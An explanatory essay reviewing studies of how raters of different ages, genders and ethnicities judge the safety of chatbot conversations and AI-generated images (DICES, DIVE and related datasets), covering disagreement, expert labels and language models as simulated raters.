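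The simplest safeguard is to have people label a sample without suggestions and compare the results, as the 2026 study of limitations sections did. This gives up some of the savings, but a requester can keep the sample small.

### Keeping the disagreement

All three studies argue that requesters should preserve more of what annotators think. Kapania and colleagues suggest tools that let developers see how a model changes when they give more weight to marginalised groups' labels. *The Consensus Trap* recommends storing the spread of annotators' answers, collecting their reasons, and letting experts from the affected communities overrule a machine's label.

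Annotators' reasons are probably more useful than the spread of their ratings alone. If four annotators in ten call a medical answer unsafe, a developer learns that it is contentious. The developer also knows what to fix if one of the four is a nurse who writes that the dose is dangerous. But written reasons take longer to collect than ratings, and someone has to read them.

The company must still decide whether its chatbot may give the answer. It could block anything that three people in ten consider unsafe, which would protect minorities better than a majority vote but would also block more replies that are harmless. A majority vote also sets a threshold, at half, but usually no one has to justify it.

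In *Reclaiming the Loop*, Munir (2026) proposes matching tasks to annotators' identities and considering their reasons when combining labels. Matching would require the kind of personal information that developers in the 2023 interviews said they struggled to get. Asking whether someone has relevant experience, such as nursing, may be easier than asking for their ethnicity or religion, and for many tasks experience is closer to what the developer needs to know. Suppliers would still have to pass the answers on to developers. Wang wrote in July 2023 that the public knew more about annotators' lives since the release of ChatGPT, but that the industry had not yet changed how it engaged with them.

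## Who judges a chatbot or an image unsafe

Most safety datasets have three to five ratings per item. That is enough for a majority vote but far too few to tell whether, for example, young women see risks that older men miss. From 2023, Wang and other researchers, mostly at Google, collected many more ratings per item to look for such patterns. They started with chatbots and moved on to AI-generated images.

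### A hundred ratings for one conversation

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,340 short conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation. The dataset also contains raters' background details, including gender, age group and ethnicity.

The larger part of the dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States. The smaller part has 350 conversations, and 123 Americans each rated all of them. The team excluded 19 of these raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

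The form had 16 or 24 safety questions, on harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. On the 16-question form, someone who clicked "yes" by mistake on 2% of questions would mark about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe. Some of the disagreement in DICES is therefore probably error, and Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate it from sincere differences of opinion.

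### Which groups reported more risk

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Of 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters, so an all-White group would probably not have judged it unsafe.

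A result from one conversation could be due to chance, so Homan and colleagues analysed about 101,000 ratings by 252 people, covering all 1,340 conversations. They used a Bayesian multilevel model to estimate how ratings differ by rater background, after allowing for some raters being stricter and some conversations being worse, and the probability that each difference is real.

The clearest difference was by age, with a probability close to 100% that younger raters reported more risk. There was an 89% chance that women reported more risk than men, but only a 38% chance that this gap was large. Ethnicity alone had no clear effect for the main groups, but it mattered in combination with gender. The odds of giving a riskier rating were roughly twice as high for South Asian women as for South Asian men, but about 40% lower for East Asian women than for East Asian men. The probability that the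 gender gap differed from the one among White raters was 94% for South Asians and 99% for East Asians.

Indigenous raters responded most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts had classed as benign to 53% for those classed as extreme. For White raters, the rise was 11 percentage points. But the study had just ten Indigenous raters, and the category groups Alaska Natives with Pacific Islanders and Indigenous Mexicans.

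The South Asian results are also hard to interpret. Raters came from India and the United States, and the model had no separate term for country, so its estimates don't separate the effect of being South Asian from that of living in India.

Demographic categories are crude stand-ins for experience, an objection *The Consensus Trap* also raises. Aroyo and colleagues accept that the categories are stand-ins and use them because social experience is hard to measure directly. The tables in Homan and colleagues suggest how much the categories leave out. In the simpler version of the model, being a woman multiplied the odds of a riskier rating by 1.25. Raters with the same background varied far more. Someone one standard deviation stricter than average had about 2.5 times the average rater's odds. A developer who knows a rater's gender can therefore predict very little about how that person will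 rate.

### Whether a group shares a view

A group can be stricter than others on average without its members agreeing on what is unsafe. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a measure of how far a group shares a view of its own:

**group association = agreement among the group's members ÷ agreement between its members and everyone else**

A result of 1 means that members agree with one another as much as they agree with outsiders. A higher result suggests a shared view, and a lower one means that they agree more with outsiders than with one another.

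Prabhakaran and colleagues applied this measure to the 350 conversations that all 104 raters had judged. White men scored highest, at 1.26, which is the ratio of their agreement among themselves (0.218) to their agreement with everyone else (0.173). They chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women scored lowest, at 0.54.

To see whether chance could produce such scores, the team repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated. They also corrected for having tested many groups, since a few will look unusual by chance. Only the score for White men, of whom there were nine, remained statistically significant after this correction.

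There were also nine Asian women. Their low score may be partly due to grouping them under one label, since South Asian and East Asian women leaned in opposite directions in the larger study. A company that recruited "Asian women" as one group could easily miss that difference.

Age groups had no significant scores here, although age gave the clearest result in the larger study. The two findings are compatible, because younger raters can report more risk overall while disagreeing about which conversations are risky. Age did matter when the team applied the measure to another dataset of offensive social media posts. The team suggests starting a project with many varied raters to find out which differences matter for that task, then recruiting raters to cover those differences.

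Researchers can also ask annotators directly about their experience. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 crowd workers judge the fairness of short texts and say which parts of their background mattered to each judgement. The answers captured reasoning that a fixed label such as "woman, 35" would miss. But the task left workers emotionally exposed and encouraged them to slow down, which requesters may not want to pay for.

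Measuring people's values could be cheaper. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a model of harm ratings by 1,416 people on 66 items. One measure of cultural values predicted the ratings even after controlling for ethnicity, age and gender. Ethnicity had no clear effect of its own. The youngest adults gave lower harm scores than people aged 25 to 34, which is another reason not to treat the age result from DICES as a general rule.

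### Experts and the need for one answer

The 350 conversations also have gold labels from Google's trust and safety experts, who write the rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five checked the label. Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

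So the varied group was more lenient, at least by majority vote. The voting rule probably explains part of this. Only a third of all ratings were "unsafe", so many conversations that a sizeable minority rated unsafe would still have passed.

Wang and her co-authors examined these disagreements in a separate study, which her Google Research profile summarises. They traced them to the structure and content of the conversations and to the reasons raters gave. They argue that developers should work out what experts and ordinary raters each capture, instead of treating the expert label as the truth.

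A company might reply that its safety policy needs one consistent answer. It can't enforce a rule that changes with the rater, and some rules exist because of the law. In a 2022 paper on subjective language tasks, Röttger and others distinguish descriptive annotation, which records what different people believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks everyone to apply the same belief.

This distinction answers much of the objection. Suppose a policy forbids a chatbot to recommend drug doses. There is usually a right answer about whether a reply recommends a dose, and a rater who thinks such advice is harmless should still mark it as a breach. But a company deciding whether to forbid such advice has good reason to find out what nurses, patients and parents think. The DICES form mixes the two kinds of task, because it has questions about breaches of company policy alongside broader questions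 about harm and bias. A "no" from a rater could mean that the reply follows the rules or that the rater sees nothing wrong with it.

### The same question for images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a similar dataset for images. It has 1,000 pairs, each made up of a text prompt and the image a model produced from it. The 637 annotators came from 30 groups of similar size, formed by combining two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the pair and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

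The team chose the pairs from an existing collection of prompts written to get unsafe images out of a model, and gave priority to those that earlier raters had disagreed on. This is a sensible way to study disagreement, but it means DIVE will contain more disagreement than an ordinary set of images would.

Even so, the average differences between groups were small. For harm to the annotator personally, a randomly chosen woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen man, where 50% would mean no difference. A Black annotator had a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a White annotator. Between generations, the highest such chance for personal harm was 50.3%, a difference that hardly matters in practice.

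Small average differences between groups can still change decisions about particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a company that uses five raters per image, drawn either from one group or from everyone else. South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 prompt-image pairs for bias that a panel of everyone else would probably have passed, about 6% of the 450 pairs in the bias category.

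Raters trained in safety policy had already labelled the same images. They and two automated filters missed many of the bias problems that the varied annotators reported. For the chatbot, the experts had been stricter than the varied annotators. But the studies combined ratings differently. DICES used a majority vote, whereas Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each person's two scores, then the most common result. Such choices greatly affect whether experts look strict or lenient.

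### What annotators wrote about the images

Scores don't show why someone objects to a picture. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyses the themes in the 5,372 comments that DIVE annotators left beside their ratings, starting with the images that drew the most comments.

One image came from a prompt about red paint over a sleeping man. Most annotators who gave a reason labelled it violent, and several said people would mistake the paint for blood. One pointed out that the prompt said paint and that viewers needed the context. A developer who checks the image against the prompt would find nothing wrong, but someone who sees it online won't have the prompt.

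Annotators also saw technical faults as harmful. Image models at the time often produced misshapen faces and misplaced limbs, which developers tend to treat as a quality problem. Some annotators found such pictures disturbing, and one thought a distorted face showed pain. Another dismissed a different distorted face as harmless. This source of harm should shrink as models make fewer of these mistakes, but Wang and colleagues warn that it may persist for groups the models depict poorly.

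Other comments were about the prompt, although annotators had been told to focus on the image. Some annotators found a prompt racist but the resulting image harmless. Nudity also tended to take precedence over other concerns, so an image that was both sexual and stereotyped might be labeled only as sexual. Wang and colleagues suggest asking annotators for a main concern and a secondary one.

A third of the annotators left no comments, while 90 left more than 20 each and must have written at least a third of the total. The comments are good evidence that annotators reason in these ways, but they don't show how common each kind of reasoning is.

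### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Every group thought the images would harm others more than themselves. The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Latino | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
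| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |

(Some gaps differ by 0.01 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

The groups differ more over harm to themselves than over harm to others. Women's average is 0.21 higher than men's for personal harm but only 0.08 higher for harm to others. When a safety form has a single question about whether an image is harmful, annotators must decide whose harm to consider, which could cause some of the disagreement between groups.

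Wang and colleagues tested whether the sexual images explained women's smaller gap. Many of them showed women, so women might have rated them as more harmful to themselves because they showed their own group. If so, removing those images should bring women's gap closer to men's.

After the researchers removed 350 sexual and gender-related pairs, women's gap was still 0.140 smaller than men's by their weighted measure, compared with 0.155 before. For ethnicity, they removed 200 pairs about race or nationality. White annotators' gap was then 0.074 larger than that of all other annotators combined, compared with 0.071 before.

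This is fairly strong evidence that pictures of the annotators' own group did not cause the differences. It would be stronger if the team had sorted the images by who appears in them, since many women presumably remained in the violent images. The ethnicity test also treats Black, Latino and Asian annotators as one group. Still, the result makes it harder for companies to justify the common shortcut of consulting women only about images of women.

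Annotators' backgrounds still mattered in some cases. For one pair involving a racial slur against Black people, all the Black annotators said the image was safe and all the others said it was unsafe. Given DIVE's design, probably only about six of the annotators were Black, but a majority vote would have overruled them.

### Moral language

Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for language expressing six kinds of moral concern, such as care, equality and purity. At least one appeared in 24.4% of the comments, 7.0% of the prompts and none of the task instructions. They conclude that annotators bring moral judgements to a task presented as neutral.

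That seems right, though the contrast is less surprising than the comparison suggests. A prompt describes a picture, while a comment often explains why the picture is harmful, which is hard to do without some moral language. GPT-4o also detected no moral language in about three-quarters of the comments.

The link between the comments and the ratings is more useful. Comments about care, equality or purity went with higher harm scores, and those about care or purity also went with slightly less agreement among annotators. A developer could use such comments to find images that need a closer look. Wang and colleagues present this as an addition to policy-based checks, not a replacement. They also recommend asking separate questions about image quality, harm to oneself and harm to others, which would be easy to add to a form.

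A 2026 journal article led by Pushkar Mishra, listed on dblp as *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, examines how different groups respond to severity. Wang is one of its 12 authors. Averages can hide differences between groups. If one group scores every image 2, and another scores mild images 0 and severe ones 4, both may average 2, but only the second group's scores help a developer decide what to fix first.

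### Safety ratings in 2026

Some newer projects take into account where a user lives when deciding what is safe. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,448 prompts covering six places in Asia, from Pakistan to Taiwan. Wang is not an author, but two of her DICES co-authors are. A typical prompt pairs a picture of an item with a question such as whether to pack it for a trip. An e-cigarette, for example, is fine in most countries but illegal to bring into Singapore.

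Judging safety by location goes some way toward a consistent answer, because local law often provides one. Parrish and colleagues also rate cultural appropriateness separately from safety. A single "unsafe" label would not distinguish an insult from a crime. For example, giving someone a clock is physically harmless, but the Chinese phrase for it sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral.

Three local raters judge each sampled response, and the majority decides the label. This is far fewer raters than in DICES, and too few to show whether a country's minorities see things differently, though the dataset keeps the individual labels.

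*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) looks for differences in the older DICES data by training a separate model on each demographic group's majority vote and comparing the rules the models learned. This can point developers to conversations that need more scrutiny, and the paper doesn't claim that identity causes the differences. But a majority vote would poorly summarize a group like the nine Asian women, who agreed with one another less than with everyone else.

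The cheapest approach is to use a language model in place of human raters. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) uses three models to rate prompts in a given demographic context. The DIVE results give some reason for caution. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small Google model to rate images as a member of a particular group, its scores had an average correlation of about 0.23 with that group's real ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without that instruction, the correlation was about 0.02.

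Larger and newer models may well do better, but developers need real people's ratings to find out. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate human answers, uses the DICES ratings for this.
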